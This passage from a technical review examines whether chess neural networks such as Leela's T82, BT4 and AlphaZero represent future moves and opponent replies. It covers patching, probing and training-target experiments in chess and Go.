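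Another problem is that patching can reveal only information that differs between the original and altered positions. In the example, the pawn takes the knight whether or not there is a piece on h6. Activations that represented only this capture would therefore be the same in both runs, and swapping them would have no effect, no matter how much T82 relied on them.

The way Jenner and colleagues chose the alterations makes this problem worse. They limited how strongly the weak network could react to an alteration, to exclude changes such as an enemy pawn that attacks the target square of the 1st move. Such a pawn gives the opponent a new reply. The limit was sensible for finding look-ahead to the 3rd move, but it tends to remove the alterations that could show whether T82 depends on the reply. In the example, a useful alteration would be a second black pawn that could take on g6 and leave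 the h-file closed.

Cruz also points out that patching one component at a time can miss information spread over several. T82 may represent its own future moves at their target squares and the opponent's moves in a more scattered form. This would reconcile the probe and patching results, but they would also be compatible if T82 represents the reply and makes little use of it. Cruz favours the view that T82 uses the information in subtle or indirect ways. The probes cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

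### Attention heads that may follow the opponent

In the example, attention head L12H12 carries information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues interpret this as a link from the 3rd move to the 1st. But the opponent's reply also puts a pawn on g6, so the head might instead link the 3rd move to that reply.

They tested this on the puzzles where the two target squares differ. Removing the weight that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the reply's square had an even smaller effect than removing the one that carries it to the 1st move's square. They conclude that the 1st move's square is probably the important one in the other puzzles too. This inference is uncertain because L12H12 matters much less in the puzzles they tested, and they suggest it may have a different function there. The head has most of its effect in the other 83% of puzzles, where the two squares are the same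 and their roles can't be separated.

Cruz found the same overlap in longer lines. L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd move's in some five-move puzzles, where the opponent's 4th move also lands on the 3rd move's square. Patching whole heads does not reveal another candidate. No single head has a strong effect in puzzles of types 122 and 123, where the reply and the 1st move have different target squares.

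A head that follows the opponent's moves may nevertheless exist. In the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner mentions one that "seems to attend to likely moves by the opponent", but he does not say which head it is, and the paper does not include it. It is one of many observations that his team never investigated in detail, often because a systematic test would have needed positions or alterations with very specific properties. The team could make a few of these by hand, but making many would have taken much longer.

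This is an anecdote, and it is unclear what "likely moves" means. The head might track moves the opponent could make in the current position, which would be useful for noticing threats. A reply, however, depends on the player's move. For example, Black's pawn can capture on g6 only after White moves a piece there. To show that the head tracks replies, one would have to find that its attention weights change when T82 ranks a different first move highest in a nearly identical position.

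Heads that attend to the opponent's pieces are not unusual in chess transformers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one in the first layer that always attends to the opponent's queen, one in layer 15 that attends to all the squares occupied by the opponent's pieces with roughly equal weights, and one in layer 11 that attends to pieces that can move to a given square. A network could combine such information to find the opponent's possible captures. These heads make Jenner's observation plausible, but they don't show that any head predicts a reply, because the information they provide describes the current position.

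### Adding a defender

If suppressing a good reply cannot make the first move look worse, a better experiment would add a good reply. Lin and colleagues came close to this in their study of BT4, a later Leela network. Their sparse approximation of the network breaks its activations into *features*, each of which responds to a particular kind of board situation. One feature responds to squares that an opposing rook defends along a rank.

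Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White's queen can take a pawn on h7 and give mate. Black's rook on f7 would defend the pawn if Black's knight on g7 were not in the way. The feature is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. They copied its activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn. BT4's probability for the queen's capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, a log odds reduction of about 1.4. Features related to the queen's attack on h7 also weakened or disappeared.

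BT4 therefore uses information about what the opponent's pieces can do. A defended pawn matters because the opponent could take the queen in reply. The experiment adds this possible reply, and the network responds correctly. But the feature belongs to the first layer, reflects where the pieces stand now, and doesn't require the network to predict which reply the opponent will choose. The result also comes from a single position, in which the opponent has no legal reply to the correct move.

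Another feature in the same position looks slightly further ahead, responding to squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with no more than two pieces in the way. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g2 to g7, the probability of a pawn capture on g7 fell from 35.78% to 32.58%. They interpret the drop as a sign that moving the pawn now seemed more dangerous. They also describe a case in which BT4 takes into account whether its own mating move stops the opponent's mating threat. These results suggest that the network represents what the opponent could do in general, which is different from predicting the reply to a particular move.

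Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on 8,648 further puzzles, chosen by the same criteria. They too compared the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves with the remaining squares, so their replication adds evidence about the player's own moves but not about the opponent's reply.

### An obvious reply and a best reply

Even a perfect probe for the reply would not show that T82 had worked out the opponent's best move, because the selected puzzles offer easier ways to find it. Sometimes only one move is legal, as in the example, and sometimes a habit such as recapturing is enough. A network could also compare several replies and pick the one that is worst for the player. When the reply is obvious, these methods usually lead to the same square, and the success of Little Demon 2 shows that finding the reply does not take much calculation.

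Using 12345 puzzles removes one of the shortcuts, since the opponent can no longer recapture on the target square of the 1st move, but forced king moves and captures elsewhere on the board remain possible. The training objective does not settle the question either, because it favours taking good replies into account but equally rewards any shortcut that leads to the same 1st move.

Distinguishing the best reply from an obvious one requires positions where they differ, such as those where the natural recapture loses quickly and a quieter move holds out. The filter largely removes these positions. If a probe trained on other puzzles recovered the quieter move from T82's activations while Little Demon 2 ranked the recapture higher, simple habits would no longer explain the result. A further test would use positions with two good first moves that call for different replies, and check whether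 the probe's output changes with the first move that T82 ranks higher.

T82 can choose good moves for the opponent when it receives the position after the 1st move as a new input, with the opponent to move. According to Cruz, it gives the correct reply a probability of at least 50% in all of the original puzzles. No experiment has yet shown that it makes the same choice one move earlier, in the forward pass that selects the 1st move.

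## Longer lines and alternative moves

The evidence so far concerns one short line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz also studied puzzles with longer solutions and positions with two promising first moves.

### Why the puzzles need sorting

Cruz's labels, such as 112 and 123, show which moves of a puzzle share a target square, and they also work for longer lines. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent takes the piece that made the 1st move, the player moves a piece to a second square, the opponent takes it there, and the player's next move, the 5th of the line, lands on a third square. The prefix M marks a line that ends in mate, and N marks one that does not. The example with the rook on h4 ends in mate, so it belongs to M112.

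The sorting matters because T82 processes these groups differently. Among three-move puzzles, patching attention head L12H12 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average in the 112 group, the largest effect of any head in any group. In 111 puzzles, where all three moves land on one square, heads L11H10 and L11H13 matter more. An average over all the puzzles mixes these cases and mostly reflects the largest group. Jenner and colleagues separated only two groups, by whether the first two moves share a target square, and counted longer puzzles such as 11234 with the 112 group. Cruz counted the longer puzzles separately and reported patching results only for groups of at least 50 puzzles.

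### The 5th and 7th moves

The 5th move is the player's third move in the line. Patching its target square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent has just taken the player's piece and the player continues elsewhere. The effect is moderate in 11234 puzzles and almost absent in 11233 puzzles, where the player takes the piece the opponent has just moved. The three groups differ only in the last two moves. In three-move puzzles, the effects of patching the 3rd move's target square rank in the same order.

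Cruz concludes that T82 probably uses similar mechanisms for the 3rd and 5th moves. If T82 had instead learned a separate rule for each distance, it would be a coincidence that the groups come out in the same order twice. The order is less reliable in other cases. When Cruz patched the 3rd move's square in some five-move puzzles, the three patterns had about equal effects.

The 7th move, the player's fourth, appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In Cruz's seven-move puzzles, patching the 7th move's target square usually has a small effect. The effect is still weakest in the pattern where the player takes the replying piece, but it is now about equal in the other two. In 1123456 puzzles, a probe finds the 7th move's target square only slightly more often in T82 than in a network with random parameters.

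For these puzzles, Cruz dropped the condition on the reply, allowed the weak network to give the 1st move a probability of up to 20%, and required T82 to give at least 50% only to the first three moves. The set may therefore include puzzles where T82 would not find the 7th move even if the game reached that point, which would weaken both the patching and the probing results. The abstract describes T82 as processing information "up to seven moves ahead", which is accurate for some groups of puzzles but gives little indication of how well T82 does this.

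### Different heads for different patterns

The head L12H12, which links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's in three-move puzzles, also links later moves' squares to the 1st move's. In 11223 puzzles it carries information directly from the 5th move's square to the 1st move's. It does the same to a lesser extent in 11234 puzzles, and a few groups of seven-move puzzles show a small effect from the 7th move's square to the 1st move's. Cruz proposes that the head responds to a pattern of three consecutive moves wherever it occurs in the line, and most strongly when the opponent takes the piece that has just moved. If the pattern occurs twice, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

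Cruz reports exceptions to this rule. In 12334 puzzles, the opponent takes the piece that made the 3rd move, so the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it mostly carries information from the 3rd move's square. In 12344 puzzles, Cruz could not identify what the head does.

L12H17, another head in the same layer, has little effect in three-move puzzles but matters in longer ones. It also carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's. According to Cruz, it does so when the opponent takes the first piece and the 4th and 5th moves then land on different squares, especially if the 5th returns to the square of the 1st. In such 11231 puzzles, T82 relies more on L12H17 than on L12H12. Cruz also lists 11222 and 12223 puzzles among those where patching L12H17 has a strong effect, though neither group fits this description.

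L12H12 carries more information back to earlier moves when the line ends in mate, while L12H17 carries more when it does not. The link from h4 to g6, the best-known evidence for look-ahead in T82, therefore comes from the kind of position in which L12H12 is most active. This difference between the heads could reflect either a general method with specialized parts or a collection of learned patterns, and the ablations do not distinguish between the two.

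### Two promising first moves

To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz needed positions where it hesitates between two 1st moves. The full Lichess database of 4,062,423 puzzles yielded only 609. The main conditions were:

- T82 gave each of two 1st moves a probability of at least 30%, and one of them was the correct move.
- After either move, T82 gave at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one 3rd move.
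- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines landed on four different squares.
- The correct line was three moves long and did not end in mate.

The last condition excludes mates because T82 seems to treat them differently. Cruz also chose altered positions that made both first moves much less attractive, so the alteration did not favor either line. Patching a single square then shows which line depends on the information on that square.

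When T82 slightly prefers move A to move B, patching the target square of B consistently raises the odds of A. Patching the target square of the 3rd move in the line starting with B often raises the odds of A too, and the same holds with A and B exchanged.

The first of these effects would occur in any policy network, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. If A and B each have 45% and the other moves share 10%, lowering B's score by 1 reduces B to 23% and raises A to 63%. The log odds of A increase by 0.73, although A's own score has not changed. The effect of the 3rd move's square is more informative because it suggests that T82's rating of B depends on how B's line continues, so T82 appears to look ahead along the line it rejects as well as the one it prefers.

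The samples are small. Cruz shows results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, which together make up 267 of the 609 puzzles. Two of the groups are below the minimum of 50 used elsewhere in the study. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, one of the first moves was noticeably more probable than the other, which Cruz thinks may have reduced the effects. The results vary between groups and are clearest in those where L12H12 is active.

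### Does this amount to search?

The result supports a limited form of search, since T82 has information about two lines and both affect its choice. But the network may compare them only at the end, when it converts its scores into probabilities. A network that used only rules of thumb would compare its moves in the same way. A stronger case for search would require evidence that the state of one line changes how T82 works out the other.

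The limited evidence mostly indicates that the lines are separate. When both lines have the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's within each line, with little exchange between the lines. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4, the later Leela network. In each position, they took the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, an overlap of 7.05% (shared features divided by all features in either set), compared with 0.17% for two random sets. Where BT4 strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature for that move changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but changed the other move's features by only 1.8%.

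In a few positions that Cruz constructed by hand, however, L12H12 also linked the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of another. In these positions, two different 1st moves lead to mate on the 3rd move. Cruz had looked for 112 puzzles of this kind in the database and found none. Cruz suggests that T82 may be evaluating several winning lines together, but a few artificial positions are weak evidence for this, especially as T82 did not always choose one of the mates.

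### Comparing replies at the opponent's turn

Cruz's test branches only at the 1st move. After that move, T82 must assign at least 70% probability to one reply and one 3rd move, and the weak network must also assign the reply a high probability. The test therefore compares the player's own options, but never two serious options for the opponent.

A best reply requires a different comparison. Under the *minimax* rule, as *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, defines it, a position is worth the maximum of the positions that follow if it is the player's turn, and the minimum if it is the opponent's. The following tree has invented values:

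| 1st move | Reply | Player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Obvious recapture | 90% |
| A | Quiet defence | 20% |
| B | Obvious recapture | 60% |
| B | Quiet defence | 40% |

The opponent would answer either move with the quiet defence, which makes A worth 20% and B worth 40%, so the player should choose B. A network that followed only the obvious recaptures would compare 90% with 60% and choose A. A network that averaged over the replies would also choose A, since the averages are 55% and 50%. To choose B, a network has to identify the quiet defence as the opponent's better reply.

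Without the quiet defences in the tree, all three methods compare 90% with 60% and choose A. Cruz's puzzles are close to this simplified case, so they cannot be used to distinguish the methods.

The opponent may have several legal moves even when one reply meets the 70% threshold. T82 might give that reply a high probability because it has compared several and ruled out the others. The design does not test this possibility.

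A direct test would use positions where the 1st move has two good replies, each calling for a different 3rd move. The 1st move works only if the player can answer both replies, so under minimax, disrupting either answer should lower the odds of the 1st move about as much as disrupting both. In Jenner's informal test with two mating sequences, by contrast, disrupting one had less effect than disrupting both. This is expected when the choice between lines is the player's own, since one working line is enough. Jenner told Filan that his team excluded positions with two good replies to keep the 3rd move unambiguous. Labelling both 3rd moves would remove the ambiguity, but the set of puzzles would be much smaller.

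### Later work on choosing a reply

Lin and colleagues did not run such a test; their comparison also concerns the player's candidate moves. In one complicated middlegame position, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice, the only move that preserves White's advantage, and they report that BT4 takes into account plausible replies such as a queen move by Black. This single case does not show that BT4 ranks that queen move above Black's alternatives.

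*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compares replies more directly, using a video generator trained on pictures of chess puzzles. Given a picture of the board, the model draws a move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply and so on, for up to eight moves. The researchers used Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, to rank every legal reply to the model's first move.

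The reply the model drew was the best one in 51.4% of puzzles after a correct first move, but in only 28.6% after a wrong one. After a correct move, the drawn reply left the player's chance of winning 3.8 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. After a wrong move, the difference was 35.9 points. Razlighi and colleagues call this "wishful thinking", because the model tends to follow its mistakes with replies that make them appear to work. A model that reliably chose the reply worst for the player would not show this pattern.

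The result does not transfer directly to Leela. The video model learned from puzzle solutions, which always begin with the correct move, so it had no examples of an opponent refuting a mistake. T82 trained on search records, which favored learning about refutations. The comparison would also be harder to make with T82, because researchers would first have to recover its predicted reply from the activations.

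## What studies of AlphaZero tested

Leela copies AlphaZero's design, so AlphaZero's network might look ahead too. Two studies by researchers at DeepMind and other institutions examined that network. One looked for human chess concepts inside it, and the other looked for concepts that strong human players lack. Both studies involve future moves, but neither tested whether the network represents them in a single forward pass.

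### Probes for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. One simple concept is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complex one is the chess engine Stockfish 8's overall score for the position. The researchers wrote 116 concepts themselves and took the rest from Stockfish's evaluation.

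After each of its 20 layers, AlphaZero's network has 256 activations for every square, or 16,384 in total. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to combine these into one number:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training minimized the probe's squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turned the result into a probability. Training used up to 100,000 positions from human games, and testing used about 30,000 more.

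The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's million-step training. For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and the untrained network, but their accuracy on the network improved quickly from about step 32,000. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

### A threat is not a reply

Several of the concepts involve the opponent. Stockfish's threat score includes things like undefended pieces, and its king safety score depends on the pieces attacking the squares around the king and the pawns sheltering it. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the output of AlphaZero's value head from six Stockfish scores. Material (the pieces each side has left) mattered early in training, while king safety and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

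The concept closest to look-ahead is the *mate threat*, which means that the opponent could give mate in one move if the player skipped their turn. Probes predicted it accurately, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. But for Stockfish's general threat score, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell.

In a longer preprint, also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) concluded that the network models the opponent's potential moves and their consequences and has learned "at least a single-move lookahead". The published version is more cautious, describing some one-step planning as "arguably" encoded.

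The caution is justified, because a threat and a reply depend on different things:

threat(s): can the opponent give mate by moving now, in position s?

reply(s, m): what does the opponent play in s after the player's move m?

A threat depends only on the present board, while a reply also depends on the move the player is about to make. In the example with the rook on h4, passing the turn to Black would not reveal the capture on g6. A threatened mate seldom appears in the principal variation, because a player who notices it will usually prevent it. A network could therefore represent mate threats perfectly and still have no information about the moves that will follow.

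Detecting a mate threat takes some calculation about an unplayed move, since the king must have no escape after the opponent plays it. But the probe gives a single answer for the whole board and does not identify the mating move. It might also rely on something that often accompanies a mate threat, such as several enemy pieces near the king. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from a feature closely correlated with it.

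They considered altering the activations to test whether the network uses a concept, but warned that this could push the network into a state it never reaches in normal play. Jenner and colleagues later reduced this problem in Leela by replacing activations with those from a real, nearly identical position.

One group of concepts records, for each of eight squares, whether the next move actually played in the human game captured a piece there. But that move is the player's 1st, which the policy already predicts. The list includes no similar concept for the opponent's reply or the 3rd move.

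### Errors in the middle of an exchange

McGrath and colleagues found another sign of look-ahead in the mistakes of the probe that predicts Stockfish's overall score from layer 10. They examined the worst 0.05% of its predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

They trace these errors to a difference between the engines. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for an unfinished exchange of pieces, because Stockfish keeps searching until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, for example after one side has captured a queen but before the other has recaptured. Its network's evaluation must then account for how the exchange will end.

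This is a good reason to expect the value head to account for the next capture, and it applies equally to Leela. The 12 positions are weaker evidence, because a network that simply rated a position higher whenever the enemy queen was open to capture would make the same errors. The probes showed that AlphaZero's network has this information. The player can also make the capture immediately, so these positions do not test anything beyond the first move.

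### Factors for the opponent's available moves

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which finds recurring patterns in the activations without any labels. For one position and one layer, the activations form a table Z with 64 rows (the squares) and 256 columns. The method approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

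Z ≈ Ω F

F contains 36 patterns, or *factors*, that are the same for all positions, and Ω contains the strength of each factor on each square. The researchers fitted the factors to 10,000 positions and drew the values in Ω on the board to see what each factor might stand for. They had 720 factors to interpret, 36 in each of 20 layers.

Some of the factors correspond to moves available to the opponent. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues show one set of factors for the player's diagonal moves and another for the opponent's. In the first layer, these factors cover moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appear in later layers. A factor in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. The researchers suggest that this count helps the network calculate exchanges, and they see it as a sign that the network considers the opponent's possible moves early in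 its computation. Another factor appears to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

Like the threat concepts, these factors describe what the opponent could do on the present board. Taken literally, the count in layer 3 would omit the pawn on h7 from the pieces that can reach g6. Such a count could help predict a reply, but it does not identify one move as the opponent's choice.

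Most of the factors in the later layers of AlphaZero's network remain unexplained. Those layers are of most interest for look-ahead, because much of the evidence for it in Leela comes from later layers. McGrath and colleagues also consider their interpretations provisional until someone tests them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

### Concepts taken from search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's search instead of from human concepts. They looked for the ideas behind its plans and called these ideas *dynamic* concepts because they apply to a sequence of positions.

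For a given starting position, the search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower or visits less. Schut and colleagues took the network's activations on the positions along a preferred line and a rejected one. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) stands for the activations on the position after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) for those on the rejected line. Such a vector stands for something that is at least as strongly present along the preferred line at every step, such as more active pieces. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, to rule out vectors that fit a single comparison by accident.

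The comparison normally includes positions in which it is the opponent's turn. If a concept concerns only the player's side, the method uses every second position. The analysis therefore includes the opponent's replies, but only as moves that have already changed the board.

One example depends on a particular reply by Black. A grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero's line first puts it on g5, Black's pawn attacks it from h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens the pawns around Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because the pawn is on h6. AlphaZero's search found Black's reply by exploring the line. The example does not show that the network represented the pawn move when it received the position with the bishop still on its starting square.

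The method could not have shown this, because the preferred and rejected lines begin from the same position. If the network looked ahead, its activations on that position would have to contain the later moves, but those activations are identical for both lines and so cannot help distinguish them. The activations that do differ come from later positions, each of which the network received as a new input.

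### The study with grandmasters

The method produced many concept vectors, so Schut and colleagues kept those that another player could learn from. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and considered the concept teachable if it then did better on the others. Requiring that such an earlier version exist removed 97.6% of the concepts. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

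Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, and together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, results improved for 8, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

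Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was small and had no comparison group. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for unusual moves in general. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than it appears.

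Even a much larger gain would not show whether the network looks ahead, because the grandmasters learned from lines that the search had calculated. Their success suggests that the puzzles for each concept have something in common, but this need not be a move that the network represents in advance.

### From Leela to AlphaZero

The best reason to expect look-ahead in AlphaZero's network is that it learned from search results, as Leela's did. But the two networks calculate good moves in very different ways.

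AlphaZero's network is convolutional, like Leela's older networks. Each layer contains two convolutions, and each convolution carries information one square further, so information takes about four layers to cross the board, compared with one in T82. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, so it can still calculate after that, but a line of play involving distant squares takes up more of those layers. The network also has no attention heads, so nothing in it corresponds directly to the head that links h4 to g6 in Leela.

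AlphaZero's policy output also differs from that of T82, which uses both the starting and target squares of a move to compute its score. McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero's final policy layers work on each square separately, and say in their preprint that every square has scores for 73 possible moves from it. The score of a move therefore comes from the final activations on its starting square alone. In AlphaZero, Jenner and colleagues' reason for looking at h4 would apply at least as much to d4, where the rook starts. Patching only target squares could therefore miss look-ahead.

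A calculation can shift to different layers even within one transformer. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and receives a player's rating as an input. Litman raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights, and removed one attention head at a time to see how much each contributed to a fork. The average depth of the contributions increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, depending on the piece. The layers and heads that matter in T82 are therefore a poor guide to where another network would do the same calculation.

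Most of the experiments on Leela could still be adapted to a convolutional network. Its activations also form an 8 × 8 grid, so researchers could patch one square at a time or train a probe on a pair of squares. An early version of the same network could replace Little Demon 2 in choosing puzzles and altered positions. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on AlphaZero itself because its developers have not released the weights. Leela's older convolutional networks would be the closest substitute.

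## Networks trained to predict the opponent's reply

Some chess networks are trained to predict the opponent's reply, so researchers can ask whether predicting it leads to better moves, and why. AlphaZero's network and T82 are not trained to do this, so researchers have to look for the reply in their activations, as *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* does with probes.

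### Several moves at once in Go

The idea of training a network to predict the opponent's reply comes from Go programs. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a convolutional network on records of human games. Similar networks had learned to predict only the next move, but this one had a separate output for each of the next *k* moves. With *k* = 3, it predicts the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's following move, all from the current board.

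Tian and Zhu hoped that training a network to predict the next *k* moves, rather than only the next one, would make it focus on a plan and provide more feedback from each training position. Networks trained with *k* = 2 or 3 had win rates about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a network trained with *k* = 1 when playing Pachi, an open-source Go program that uses tree search. Each win rate comes from 300 games, so its standard error is at most about 3 points. Going from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 adds only the opponent's reply, and Tian and Zhu report diminishing returns from further moves, so predicting the reply seems to account for much of the gain.

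The networks improved much less at predicting the next human move, which they got right about 57% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an earlier network by another team. Tian and Zhu point out that some moves matter far more than others. A network can predict most routine moves and still lose by missing the one or two that decide the game.

Of the two programs they first released, the one with *k* = 1 won 71.5% of its games against Pachi and the one with *k* = 3 won 88.7%. This 17-point difference probably overstates the effect of predicting more moves, because the *k* = 3 program also learned from professional games instead of amateur ones and received four more grids of input.

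### KataGo's extra target

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, applied the idea to a program that learns from its own games. KataGo trains much as AlphaZero does, with each move's share of the search visits as the target for the policy. On the next turn, the search runs for the opponent and produces another set of visit shares. Wu uses these as a second target for the *earlier* position, before the player has moved. This adds a term to the quantity that training reduces:

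−0.15 Σ π_opp(m) log p_opp(m)

Here π_opp(m) is the share of visits that move *m* receives on the opponent's turn, and p_opp(m) is the probability the network gave *m* one turn earlier. The term has the same form as the one for the player's own move, but 15% of its weight.

The final layer of KataGo's policy output has one channel for the player's move and another for the opponent's reply. Both are computed from the same activations, and neither is an input to the other. Wu notes that the predicted reply "is never actually used for play". Training KataGo to predict the reply can therefore improve its play only by changing the activations that all the outputs share.

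To measure the effect, Wu trained a version of KataGo without the reply target. After about two days of training, it was rated 1255 Elo, compared with 1329 for the full version. The 74-point difference gives the full version an expected score of about 60% against the other. Without the target, KataGo needed about 1.30 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu calls this a "modest but clear benefit" and reports that the benefit was small early in training and grew later.

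The rating games used search with 1,600 visits per move, so they measure the strength of the whole engine. The benefit may have come through the value output as well as the policy.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from predicting the opponent in particular. Wu describes the target as a form of *regularization*, which keeps a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. Other extra targets can do this too. When Wu removed the targets for the final score and for which player ends up owning each point on the board, the rating fell by 190 points, more than twice the drop from removing the reply target. Wu suggests that even in tasks without an opponent, a program could benefit from predicting its own future actions.

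KataGo's output also does not specify which 1st move the reply answers. The network produces one set of probabilities for the current position, so its best possible prediction is an average over the moves the player might make:

p_opp(r) = Σ Pr(m) · Pr(r | m)

where the sum runs over the player's possible moves *m*, and *r* is a reply. Suppose a chess network had such an output and met many positions like the example with the rook on h4. If the player moved the knight to g6 in 60% of them, the ideal output would give the pawn's capture on g6 a probability of 60%, although the capture is certain once the knight has moved. The remaining 40% would go to replies to other moves. To choose the knight move by looking ahead, a network needs the probability of the capture *given* the knight move, which this target does not ask for separately. Tian and Zhu's outputs have the same limitation, because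 each one predicts its move from the current board alone.

### Extra targets in chess

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program with a similar target. Its training includes a "next-policy" loss, presumably for predicting the search result on the following turn, weighted at 0.15 as in KataGo. Another loss, weighted at 0.1, trains the network to predict how much longer the game will last.

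Leela's developers have also drawn on Wu's work. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* credits Go research, including KataGo, for the extra training targets of a 243-million-parameter network, but does not list the opponent's reply among them. The extra policy target is a flattened version of the visit shares for the player's own move. One of the value targets is a moving average of later evaluations, with an expected depth of six. This average depends on the opponent's later moves, but the network only has to predict how good the position will become, not the moves themselves.

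### Generating a line before moving

In KataGo, the predicted reply cannot directly affect the chosen move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffuSearch, a chess model in which the predicted reply can. DiffuSearch is a *diffusion* model, a type best known for generating images by removing noise in small steps. Its input is the current position as text, followed by blanks for the first move, the position after it, the opponent's reply, the next position, and so on up to the fourth move.

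DiffuSearch fills the blanks in 20 steps. In each step, it proposes a symbol for every blank, keeps those it gives the highest probability, and blanks the rest again. It blanks fewer symbols each time, until the line is complete. All the symbols can influence one another, so a provisional reply can lead the model to revise the first move. This gives it more opportunity to take the reply into account than a network that chooses its move in a single forward pass.

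The opponent's moves in the training data come from Stockfish 16. Ye and colleagues took positions from Lichess games and, starting from each one, had Stockfish choose the best move for each side in turn, so the moves may differ from those played in the original game. In one of their examples, White advances a pawn to d4, Black's pawn captures it, White's knight recaptures, and Black moves a knight to f6.

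Stockfish compares the possible replies when it creates the training data, so DiffuSearch only has to produce a probable line. It does not have to generate several replies and pick the one that is worst for the player.

Ye and colleagues compared the model with a *one-step policy*, a network of the same basic design that learned to predict only Stockfish's next move. They also combined this policy with a value network in a tree search of 100 simulations per move. In the table, "agreement" is the share of test positions in which a method chose the same move as Stockfish.

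| Training games | Method | Agreement | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One-step policy | 22.1% | 4.0% | 1075 |
| 10,000 | Policy with tree search | 27.3% | 6.9% | 1186 |
| 10,000 | DiffuSearch | 41.3% | 39.5% | 1728 |
| 100,000 | One-step policy | 36.6% | 20.8% | 1467 |
| 100,000 | Policy with tree search | 38.1% | 20.7% | 1469 |
| 100,000 | DiffuSearch | 48.7% | 58.5% | 1995 |

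DiffuSearch is clearly better than both the one-step policy and tree search. With ten times as much data, its lead in agreement shrinks from 19 to 12 points over the one-step policy and from 14 to 11 points over tree search, but its lead on puzzles grows.

The tree search in this comparison is weak. With the larger training set, it adds only 2 Elo points to the one-step policy, whereas search makes Leela much stronger. Ye and colleagues found little improvement beyond 50 simulations and suggest that errors in the value network accumulate. The result shows that generating a line can beat search with a poor value network, but it does not show that generating a line can replace search in a strong engine.

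### How much the reply contributes

A model that generates only the first move agrees with Stockfish in 23.4% of positions. Ye and colleagues found that adding both the position after the first move and the opponent's reply raises agreement to 37.4%. Extending the line to the fourth move raises it to 41.3%, and extending it to the eighth raises it only to 41.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from adding the first new position and the reply together, and other experiments suggest that the position matters more.

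In these experiments, Ye and colleagues kept Stockfish's 1st move in the training data but changed what followed:

| What follows the 1st move in training | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

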